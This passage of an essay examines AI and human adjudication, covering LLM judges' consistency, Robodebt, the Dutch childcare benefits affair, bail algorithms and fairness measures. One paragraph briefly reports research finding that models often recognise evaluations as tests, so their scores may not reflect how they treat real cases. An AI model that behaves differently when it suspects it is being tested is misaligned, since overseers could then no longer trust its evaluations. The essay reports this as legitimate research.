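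Judges may have avoided the cap out of fairness, but most of them did not say so. Seventeen South Dakota judges chose Nebraska when the expected answer was Kansas, and none of them mentioned the cap. Paul Cassell, by contrast, said openly that Weldon Angelos's sentence was unjust. An appeal court cannot review a moral reason that a judge never states, and Rodgers's lawyers could not have answered it. By comparison with the seventeen judges, a third of GPT-4o's wrong answers in the same situation referred to the cap.

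Posner and Saran warn against concluding from the perfect score that the machine did better than the judges. Realists think that judges' departures from formal law help the law develop and keep it acceptable to the public. If they are right, a machine that never departs from formal law could endanger the rule of law. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps on damages, and the Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. But those courts relied on constitutional rights rather than quietly ignoring a statute. GPT-5 might have accepted a constitutional argument too, but nobody in the experiment made one.

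In their earlier paper, Posner and Saran make a weaker argument, that GPT-4o cannot be a better judge than the professionals because it decided like the students. Students may well be better than judges at applying a precedent they have just read, and worse at most of a judge's other work. Posner and Saran admit that they have no objective standard for who decided best. They suggest that machines might handle low-stakes disputes under mechanical rules, with judges able to review the results.

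### What counts as reasonable

The models in both experiments had briefs and precedents to work from, but people who have to decide what is reasonable often have much less. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 to give a number for what is legally reasonable in 25 situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home and how long a 12-year-old can stay at home alone. About 250 people answered the same questions, and another 250 said what would be ideal.

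Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgements fairly well. Most of the models' answers fell within the range of the people's answers, but on 23 of the 25 questions the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. Some gaps were large. When asked how long the government could reasonably detain an immigrant before removal, the median person said 10 days, while the median model answer was 90. People wanted a car manufacturer to spend 15 per cent of its profits on extra safety features, while the models' answer was 5 per cent. For how long a criminal defendant should wait for trial, people's answer was six weeks and the models' was 12.

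Patel and colleagues see signs that the models' answers favour governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to test for this. The answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. Part of the detention gap may instead come from the models giving the legal rule when they were asked what would be reasonable. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order.

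The models also agreed with one another more than people do. Nearly all of them answered 24 hours for the landlord's notice, which treats a standard as a rule. The prompt partly encouraged this by omitting any facts about the tenant or the repair and requiring a number without reasoning.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from Thai bar exams. On points the marking rules didn't cover, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, and 22 of the models used the majority's reading. If officials disagree about how soon a woman just out of hospital should post a form, some claimants will get a stricter official than others. Having one model decide every appeal would remove that unfairness, but it would also remove the minority view, which may be the better one.

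### Asking the same question twice

A single model can also give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 disputes that had divided US appeal judges two to one and put each to three models 20 times in identical words, using settings meant to minimise randomness. Claude 3.5 still named different winners across the repeats on 10.6 per cent of the disputes, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent.

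A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair gave different weight to the arguments or interests. Two careful judges might disagree in the same way, but a litigant would object to losing because the court happened to use one run of the model rather than another. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his job after tossing a coin in a child custody case.

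Newer models seem more consistent. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), repeating a question changed the verdicts of frontier models in 2 to 9 per cent of trials, although this is not the share of questions that received contradictory verdicts. When Posner and Saran repeated their 100 war crimes decisions with GPT-4o, 24 outcomes changed. GPT-5 gave the same decision every time in the accident case, but that case pointed towards one answer, unlike the 500 divided appeals. Judges are inconsistent too. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), most bail judges decided similar cases the same way only 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

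A language model's answer to a legal question can vary more when the question is reworded than when it is repeated. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on the ordinary meaning of legal terms. Changing the form of the question produced both possible answers in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and question. Jonathan Choi later tested GPT-4.1 with reworded legal questions. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed his results in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) and found that the model answered three of five questions fairly consistently but split almost evenly between answers on the other two.

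Rewording instructions still affects models that grade text. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Rewording the instructions cut the models' agreement from 0.89 to 0.24, while people's fell by only about 0.1. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 models four tasks and also found lower agreement after rewording on all four. Grading text differs from deciding a case, though, and GPT-5 gave the same 200 answers when Posner and Saran changed its instructions. A benefits office could treat claimants alike by using one fixed prompt for all of them, but whoever wrote the prompt might settle the close cases without realising it.

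### Checking for a right answer

James Grimmelmann, Ben Sobel and David Stein call experiments in legal interpretation by models "brittle and arbitrary" in *Generative Misinterpretation* (The Laboratorium, 2025). They also argue that no experiment can show whether a model has interpreted a text correctly, because there is no accessible record of the text's true legal meaning to check against. Court decisions are one possible check. Scher's *Beyond Words* (2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, with a US appeals court in eight cases. The model and the court disagreed half the time about whether a text was ambiguous, but the comparison doesn't show which of them was right.

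Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a term in each, and asked people and language models to predict what it said, so that the answers could be checked against the original. Members of the public chose correctly about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 per cent of the time, and the models 88 per cent. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other parts of a contract to favour one side, the models' predictions shifted towards that side, so they were responding to the details of the deal. The models were nearly perfect on commercially normal terms but right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had agreed something unusual.

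This is impressive, but what two companies agreed is a question of fact, whereas a good-cause appeal has no hidden clause to recover. A model that predicts the usual answer well may also do worst with unusual claimants, who most need somebody to think about their cases.

### Moral reasons and trained values

Researchers have no set of correct answers for moral dilemmas either, so they often compare models with people. In 2025 Christoph Engel and colleagues tried to prompt several GPT models to resolve moral dilemmas as human subjects do. Posner and Saran report that this had mixed success at best. A model could respond to good reasons and still fail to match the human subjects, who may have had bad ones. A better test would change a morally relevant fact and check whether the model's answer changes.

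The accident case comes close to doing this, because applying the cap costs an injured woman $500,000. GPT-4o and two Llama models tended somewhat to avoid the cap, as the judges did, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not. Posner and Saran suggest that the first three may have absorbed a common view that caps are unjust. The models that followed the law best therefore showed the least sign of responding to this moral consideration. They may still be able to recognise it, since they were asked only which state's law applied, not whether the result was fair.

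Developers can try to train better moral judgement into a model, but that judgement has to carry over to cases the training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that some of it carries over. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved results on that test, but not in separate audits. Later that year Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

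A model trained only on past good-cause decisions could have the same problem with an excuse that doesn't appear in them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models often identify a case as a possible test. Even a good score on invented appeals may therefore not show how a model would treat real ones.

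## What happened when welfare decisions were automated?

Governments automated benefit decisions long before language models existed. Norway was already using fully automated decisions to calculate housing benefits in 1972, according to Langford's *Taming the Digital Leviathan*. The two best-known failures came later, in Australia and the Netherlands, with systems that could not weigh a claimant's excuse. The Australian system spread people's annual pay evenly over fortnights, and the Dutch one ranked applications by risk. Both changed the work of officials who had previously had some freedom to decide cases themselves.

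### Officials at the counter

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out. They have too many cases and too little time, and their supervisors see little of what they do. They cope by inventing routines, such as concentrating on the people who are easiest to help, and these routines become the policy that the public experiences.

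A caseworker may notice that a man is holding his letter upside down because he cannot read it. She can read it to him, tell him which document will satisfy the rule, or treat an appeal that arrived on day 29 as meeting the 28-day deadline. She can also use that discretion to say nothing about the document, or to make a man she finds rude come back three times. He will have trouble appealing against her failure to help.

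The political theorist Bernardo Zacka worked as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency and wrote about it in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He describes how staff drift towards one way of seeing their clients. Some become indifferent and simply process people. Enforcers look for cheats, while caregivers spend a lot of time on one client as the queue grows. Zacka thinks each type notices something real but goes wrong by noticing nothing else. Colleagues can correct one another, because an enforcer who works beside a caregiver hears another view of the same client. An office that puts every case through one program loses this correction and applies whichever attitude the program's designers built in.

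Langford warns critics of automation against romanticising the officials it replaces. Welfare bureaucracies excluded and spied on poor people before computers were introduced, and human decisions have always reflected prejudice, laziness and error. He thinks the aim should be to minimise danger from both people and machines.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they are short of money. For years, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that claimants reported with the annual figures that employers gave the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to look more closely. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the claimants and, if necessary, asked employers when the claimants had been paid.

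In 2015 the government approved a plan, which became known as Robodebt, to pursue 866,857 mismatches, mostly online and with as little staff work as possible. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software checked the income that people on benefits had reported. The software took a person's pay for the year from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income. If they did not, the department demanded money back.

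Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, or A$26,000 in all. She then stops work to study and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. She can earn A$200 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and then loses 50 cents of it for every extra dollar she earns.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
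|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | None claimed | A$100 |

On the averaged figures, she received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,200. Robodebt could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing it to A$5,720. In fact, she owes nothing. Averaging moved half her wages into months when she had no job. She claimed no benefit in the months when she worked, so those months cannot offset the error.

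Robodebt's income averaging misstated the earnings of Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for six months and then received a student benefit. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by Peter Whiteford in The Conversation, describes her case and his analysis of government data for the royal commission. Among people on the main benefits who had earnings, about 3 to 10 per cent had a stable income over the year, depending on the benefit. Averaging therefore gave the wrong fortnightly income for nearly everyone it was likely to be used on.

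Before automation, staff in a 2015 manual trial were already raising debts from tax office figures when people did not respond. Automation let the department do this on a much larger scale. After a limited release involving about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notifications a week in September 2016.

Automation also removed the steps at which an officer might have discovered the mistake. Claimants now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect that most would not answer and that the software would average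 their pay.

### Warnings from staff

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists warnings from public servants, including the department's own staff, that began before the scheme did. In November 2014, David Mason, an official in the separate department responsible for welfare policy, called the proposal flawed because the law assessed income by the fortnight. In 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote that managers were asking staff "to ignore evidence that no debt exists".

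Taylor later warned that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017 after nobody acted on her warnings. Luke Baker reviewed disputed decisions for Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. He told the royal commission that the way debts arose seemed "bizarre or magical". Managers told staff "over and over" that the system was working as intended, Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*.

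Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal also rejected averaging in some cases. The department corrected those claimants' debts but kept averaging everyone else's pay. Because the tribunal did not publish these decisions, other claimants could not learn from them. In 2018 a law firm drafted advice that the method was not permissible, but the government never had the advice finalised. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that averaged pay could not prove a debt without further evidence.

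In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Many deaths connected to the debts have been documented.

The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the proposal put to Cabinet did not mention income averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Officials later misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, about the legal advice they had received. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that 12 current and former public servants broke their code of conduct 97 times.

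The Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of A$112 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful and attributed the failure to incompetence, remarking that, given a choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. After new evidence emerged at the royal commission, the claimants added an allegation of deliberate or reckless abuse of office, and in June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found the same year that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer them for prosecution because key admissions could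 not be used in a criminal trial.

Taylor and Mason had judged soundly, but senior officials could ignore them because the scheme no longer needed their agreement. Under the old process, an officer who doubted a debt could ring the employer before raising it, whereas under Robodebt she emailed a manager. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programs, a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit it. It also wanted agencies to make their rules and algorithms available so that independent experts could check them, since an outsider with the averaging rule and one casual worker's payslips could have found the error in an afternoon.

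### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. Parents pay the rest. For years, the tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to none of the benefit.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 and the state pays 90 per cent, leaving her to pay €1,000. She can produce receipts for only €700 of that. Under a proportional rule, she would be entitled to 90 per cent of the €9,700 she can account for, or €8,730, and would pay back €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to pay back the whole €9,000.

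Human officials applied this rule, and human judges upheld it. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, did so until October 2019, when it decided that parents who had paid part of their share could keep part of the benefit. The statute's wording had not required such a harsh reading, and in 2021 the court's president apologised. Like the American judges who returned people to slavery, these judges had said the law required something that they had some power to change.

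From 2013, the tax authority also used a self-learning model to give applications risk scores, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The model could therefore expose foreign parents to more checks without evidence of wrongdoing, and officials had no easy way to notice this.

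The score affected who was checked, and the rule determined what happened if the check found a missing receipt. Making the score fair without changing the rule would have spread the financial ruin more evenly but not prevented it. Under a proportionate rule, the mother with the missing receipts would have owed €270, although the biased score would still have subjected too many foreign parents to insulting inspections. Both outcomes would have been unacceptable, but the rule caused most of the families' financial losses.

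The authority also picked out innocent people without using the model. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of about 300 families because its fraud investigators suspected the childminding agency they all used. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised in a memo that it had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the 2020 report of a parliamentary inquiry, criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating them.

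The Dutch officials and judges had much of what Robodebt took away from Australian staff, including individual files and the power to ask questions. Their involvement did not protect the parents, because they treated the rule as beyond their control. Some probably thought the rule was unfair but that fairness was someone else's responsibility. Lower courts generally followed the Council of State, so parents could not count on finding a more sympathetic judge, just as they could not if copies of one model decided every case.

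A language model would not necessarily have done better. A model trained on Dutch judgments published before October 2019 would have learned the all-or-nothing rule as settled law and could have written excellent reasons for taking the €9,000. It might have helped if the authority had also asked the model whether the result was out of proportion to the missing receipts. But the authority could have asked any of its own staff the same question, and Palmen's superiors had a written answer of that kind.

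### Benefits without an application

In both scandals, the authorities were trying to get money back. Governments can also use their records to find people they owe money to. Since 2015, Austria has paid family allowance after most births in the country without waiting for the parents to apply. Estonia introduced a similar service in 2019. When the state detects a birth in its population register, it offers the parents the benefits they qualify for, and they only have to confirm the details.

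For parents of a newborn, a system that requires no form is better than a sympathetic caseworker. They have no deadline to miss, so a mother who is in hospital for a month loses nothing. Nobody has to judge whether she had a good excuse, and no official can make her wait because he dislikes her accent.

Child benefit can be paid automatically where entitlement depends mainly on facts that the state already records, such as the child's birth and the parents' residence. A benefit that depends on how far an illness limits someone's life would be much harder to automate. Automatic payment can also miss people whose records are incomplete, so they still need an office where they can apply. In October 2025 the Canadian government announced that it would file tax returns automatically for people on low incomes, many of whom miss out on benefits because they never file. It aims to reach up to 5.5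 million people by the 2028 tax year.

When the state pays benefits automatically, it will sometimes pay too much, and someone has to decide in advance what happens then. The Dutch childcare benefit was quick and generous at first because parents received the money before anyone had checked their receipts. A government that wants to pay quickly without ruining families could write off small overpayments and reclaim larger ones in proportion. This is a moral choice about who should bear the cost of mistakes, and the software then applies it to every family.

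Australia is now compensating people for another unlawful calculation. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains that when the benefits agency was unsure exactly when someone had earned their wages, it spread the money across two or more payment fortnights, even where the law did not allow it. The Department of Social Services (2026) is offering payments to people with such debts from between 2003 and 2020. They must apply by 29 January 2027, or up to 12 months later if they have "special circumstances". Someone will have to decide whether that covers, for example, a woman who spent that January in hospital but whose sister could have sent in the form.

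## Are people owed a human decision or only a better one?

After Robodebt, many Australians would probably want a person to decide whether they owed the government money. The Dutch parents ruined by the childcare benefits rule might not find that reassuring, since people applied and upheld it. The African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States have nonetheless all endorsed some form of a right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision*. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks this is the wrong right to ask for.

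In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) describes one case that favors human decisions and one that favors automated ones. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and nobody noticed the error until one official took the trouble to look. Flint, Michigan, used software that was very good at locating defective water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped the software under public pressure, and the people who took over found defective pipes far less often.

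Huq thinks a right to a human decision must guarantee a person's judgement after software has classified someone, because people are already involved in choosing any machine's data and goal. He doubts that judgement at that stage is worth a legal right. American courts promise litigants procedures that keep the overall risk of error acceptably low, not a correct result in every case. If software makes fewer mistakes than officials, a right to accuracy is a reason to use the software. Bias in software isn't a decisive reason to prefer officials either, because they are biased too, and if they are less accurate, they may make more mistakes in the same unequal pattern. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

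According to the better decision argument, people are owed a good decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cary Coglianese, another American law professor, endorses this view in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He points out that governments already do many important things without giving reasons, such as stopping people in the street or declining to hear their appeals. He also mentions eBay's automated system for disputes between buyers and sellers, whose users are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. Unlike benefit claimants, though, unhappy eBay customers can shop elsewhere.

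Huq thinks the remedy for a flawed program is usually a better program rather than a person who corrects its mistakes one at a time. Robodebt partly supports him, since the tribunal's rulings corrected only individual debts. But Catherine Taylor needed somewhere to live, and improving the background check a year later would not have helped her find it. Her complaint was also how people learned that the check was wrong. An office can correct one person's case and then use it to repair the program, so claimants do not have to choose between an individual correction and a better program.

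Huq makes an exception for decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", which he would not give to machines. A program could count how many days late a benefit appeal was, but a person would decide whether the claimant's sister should have posted the form. Cox (2026) observes in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that this exception rested partly on what software could do when Huq wrote. Language models can now produce passable moral arguments, so a defender of machines may see no reason to limit them to tasks like counting days.

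### The bail study

The best-known evidence for the argument that people are owed only a better decision comes from bail decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges' decisions with a machine-learning program's. They used cases in which the law required judges to consider only the defendant's risk, so the judges and the program had roughly the same task.

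Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. He might have behaved differently from a released defendant with the same age, charge and record, because the judge may have jailed him for something the file doesn't mention, such as a gang tattoo. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine* that the study dealt with this by using differences between judges. Courts had assigned the cases at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the lenient judges released people much like those whom the strict judges jailed. The researchers used the later behaviour of those released to estimate what the strict judges' defendants might have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

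The program's choices could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. In this study, "crime" mostly meant failing to appear in court. Alternatively, the program could have cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) translates the second figure into about 20,000 fewer people jailed each year in a city that jails 50,000. Most of them would be African-American or Hispanic, since those two groups accounted for nearly 90 per cent of jail stays.

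The judges had trouble telling bad risks from very bad ones, and released defendants with a 75 per cent risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They paid too much attention to the current charge and too little to the defendant's record, so they released dangerous people accused of something minor and jailed fairly safe people accused of something serious. A second program, which learned only to imitate the judges, also did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general policy without their day-to-day lapses.

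These gains came from a simulation, and later research has been less favourable to machines. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 and estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes. A program would do better on the decisions where they made those mistakes, but whether it should replace every decision depended on how one weighed jailing people against the harm they might do if released.

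Most American courts that use a score use a simpler one than the program in the study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that pretrial scores typically achieve 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of them, the Public Safety Assessment, did worse than judges in a 2025 analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the field trial behind that analysis. Judges who saw the score made about as many errors as judges who did not.

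Some judges have an advantage over the software. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances in the case report. The study covered only 62 judges, so this is suggestive at best. Still, even for prediction, "human or machine?" is too crude a question, because the answer depends on the judge and the program.

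Bail in these cases also suits the argument that people are owed only a better decision unusually well. The law asked the judge only to predict whether a defendant would come to court, and courts could later see whether a released defendant did. By contrast, no later event will show whether an office was right to expect a sick woman to call her sister.

### Inconsistent judges

Defenders of machines also point out that people's fate often depends on which judge they get. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges who were assigned cases at random. The order of cases may matter too, since some asylum judges seem less likely to grant a claim after granting the previous one, as if they expected a run of grants to end.

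The most famous example, a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards, is also among the most doubtful. Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that the boards granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a meal break. Many readers concluded that hunger makes judges harsher. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who seldom get parole, tended to come last. Andreas Glöckner later showed that part of the pattern could arise if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break, since favourable rulings take longer. The study is therefore poor evidence for replacing judges, and the asylum research is better evidence for the same point.

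People who want a human decision often want someone to consider their whole situation, but judges may consider less of it than they say. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* discusses two examples. US courts apply tests with up to 13 factors to decide whether two trademarks could be confused, but only two of the factors seem to affect the result. In research on British bail decisions, a rule with two factors best predicted the choices of three-quarters of the participants.

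Some disagreements between judges are moral differences rather than errors. A strict judge may accept jailing more harmless people in order to release fewer dangerous ones, and a lenient judge may prefer the opposite. Making every judge follow one program would settle that disagreement without showing that either judge was mistaken. But the bail study suggests that values don't explain everything. Strict judges jailed extra people from all over the list, including some of the safest. If they had simply tolerated less risk, they would have jailed the next most dangerous defendants instead.

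Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the habit of justifying machines by listing human failings. They argue that such comparisons leave out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. A program that rejected every late appeal from a hospital patient would be more consistent than any group of officials, but its decisions would be worse than those of most officials.

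### Two measures of fairness

Anyone who claims that a machine decides better has to define "better." Fairness between groups is a good test case because reasonable definitions of it conflict.

In an invented example, Groups A and B each have 100 defendants. If everyone were released, 40 people in Group A and 20 in Group B would miss their court date. Each defendant gets a score of high or low risk, and the court jails those with a high-risk score.

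| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court | 40 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 60 | 20 |
| Rated high risk and would miss court | 36 (60% of 60) | 12 (60% of 20) |
| Rated low risk and would miss court | 4 (10% of 40) | 8 (10% of 80) |
| Would attend, but rated high risk | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Would miss court, but rated low risk | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

A high rating means a 60 per cent risk in both groups, and a low rating means a 10 per cent risk, so the score's maker can say that the score treats the groups alike. But among defendants who would have come to court, those from Group A are four times as likely to go to jail as those from Group B.

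Better programming cannot remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group who would miss court, *t* the share of those people whom the score rates high, and *v* the share of high ratings that prove correct. The score correctly flags *pt* of the group. Since those are a fraction *v* of everyone it flags, it wrongly flags *pt*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the share who would attend, 1 − *p*, gives the rate of wrongful flags among them:

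*p*/(1 − *p*) × *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, this rate must also differ unless every high rating is correct.

The court could reduce Group A's rate to 10 per cent by releasing three-quarters of its high-risk members at random. It would then jail 15 of the 60 high-risk people in Group A and all 20 in Group B, although all 80 have the same 60 per cent risk. On average, 27 more people from Group A would miss court. Somebody has to decide which result is less unfair.

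The same arithmetic applies to judges, as Huq and Cox both point out, so it is no reason to prefer judges. But it is a problem for a right to a "well-calibrated" decision. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, 60 per cent of the people it rates at 60 per cent miss court. The score in the table is perfectly calibrated in this sense. Huq means something broader that includes equality, but then a court needs to know which kind of equality he means.

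The choice of measure affects what researchers find. A review of 11 studies concluded that pretrial scores were generally about as accurate for different racial groups, although three found them less accurate for defendants of colour. The review mostly checked whether a rating meant the same thing for each group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that comparing rates of wrongful flags might have led to a different conclusion.

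The cut-off is another moral choice. A court that jails people at a 20 per cent risk will lock up more harmless defendants than one that jails them only at 45 per cent, and no data can show how many wrongful jailings are worth one prevented crime. Speed also matters. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to use AI to cut the time taken by each unemployment benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes, with a human referee reviewing each recommendation. A claimant who cannot pay her rent might accept a slightly higher risk of error to get an answer this week, though someone with savings might not.

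### The judge who tosses a coin

Defenders of human judges often say that people can explain their decisions and machines cannot. Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, treats this as their best argument and tries to show that it fails.

The explanation they want must describe how the decision-maker actually reached the result and justify the result by that same reasoning. If a judge always rules in favour of attractive women, a sound legal opinion does not fix the problem, because its reasons are not the ones he acted on. Complex software may fail to provide either the description or the justification. Its workings can be too complicated for anyone to follow, or they can be clear but rest on a correlation that nobody can make sense of. A simpler program can approximate what the complex one does, but that approximation did not produce the decision.

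Cox argues that an honest, intelligent judge will also often fail to give a matching explanation. The reason is normative uncertainty, or being unsure what one ought to do even when all the facts are known. In her example, a security researcher called Turner sees a driverless car heading for a crowded junction. Turner hacks into it and steers it into a cyclist, Primo, who sues her. The judge finds two theories of what the judge should do equally likely. Under one, nobody may use another person's body as a mere means of saving others, so Primo wins. Under the other, public necessity is a complete defence, so Turner wins. Under each theory, the opposite ruling is an obvious and serious mistake.

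Since the judge can see no difference between the options, it is rational for him to toss a coin. Suppose Turner wins. If the judge writes that he tossed a coin, his ruling is wrong on both theories, because both say the case has a clear answer. He should therefore write an ordinary opinion about public necessity and leave out the coin. The same is true if he breaks the tie by asking which party can better afford the loss. In either case, his written reasons may be respectable, but they don't explain why Turner won.

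This argument is ingenious, and it applies even to judges who are neither biased nor lazy, but it works only if the case is clear under both theories. On many theories of judging, some cases are close, and a judge who holds such a theory can say so in her opinion without contradicting herself. Paul Cassell said that he thought Weldon Angelos's sentence was unjust and explained why he was imposing it. Cox has shown that litigants cannot count on a matching explanation from a good judge, which weakens the contrast with machines, but she has not shown that such explanations are rare. Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment is better evidence that they are rare, since none of the federal judges mentioned the sympathy that seems to have influenced them.

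A less demanding version of the argument appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), which summarises an article by the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira. De Oliveira argues that a court's power to bind people depends on reasons that a human judge has written and can defend. The losing party can attack those reasons on appeal whether or not they match what went on in the judge's head. Cox's coin does not undermine this version, but the argument is now about who has the authority to decide rather than who explains better.

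### Two theories and three options

The same uncertainty is a problem for machines, because the better decision argument assumes that designers either know what a better decision is or can choose a reasonable goal and build a program to pursue it. Cox calls the second approach "just pick" and thinks it involves two mistakes.

A program built only on the most probable moral theory can take a needless risk of acting wrongly. Suppose a benefits office is 51 per cent confident in a theory that allows it to accept or reject a late appeal, and 49 per cent confident in one that requires it to accept. Accepting is acceptable under both theories, but a program built only on the first might reject the appeal.

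A program that follows the likelier theory also takes no account of how serious each possible mistake would be. Suppose the office is 90 per cent confident in a strict theory on which accepting an appeal would be a minor mistake, and 10 per cent confident in a theory on which rejecting it would be a grave injustice. The program will reject the appeal because the strict theory is likelier.

One might do better by weighting each moral theory by one's confidence in it. Suppose a judge must choose between releasing a defendant before trial, releasing him under supervision, and detaining him. She is 60 per cent confident in a theory that prioritises the liberty of unconvicted people, and 40 per cent confident in one that prioritises protecting possible victims. Each option gets a score from 0 to 10 under each theory. To get an option's expected value, she multiplies its score under each theory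 by her confidence in that theory and adds the results.

| | Liberty theory (60%) | Protection theory (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Supervision | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |
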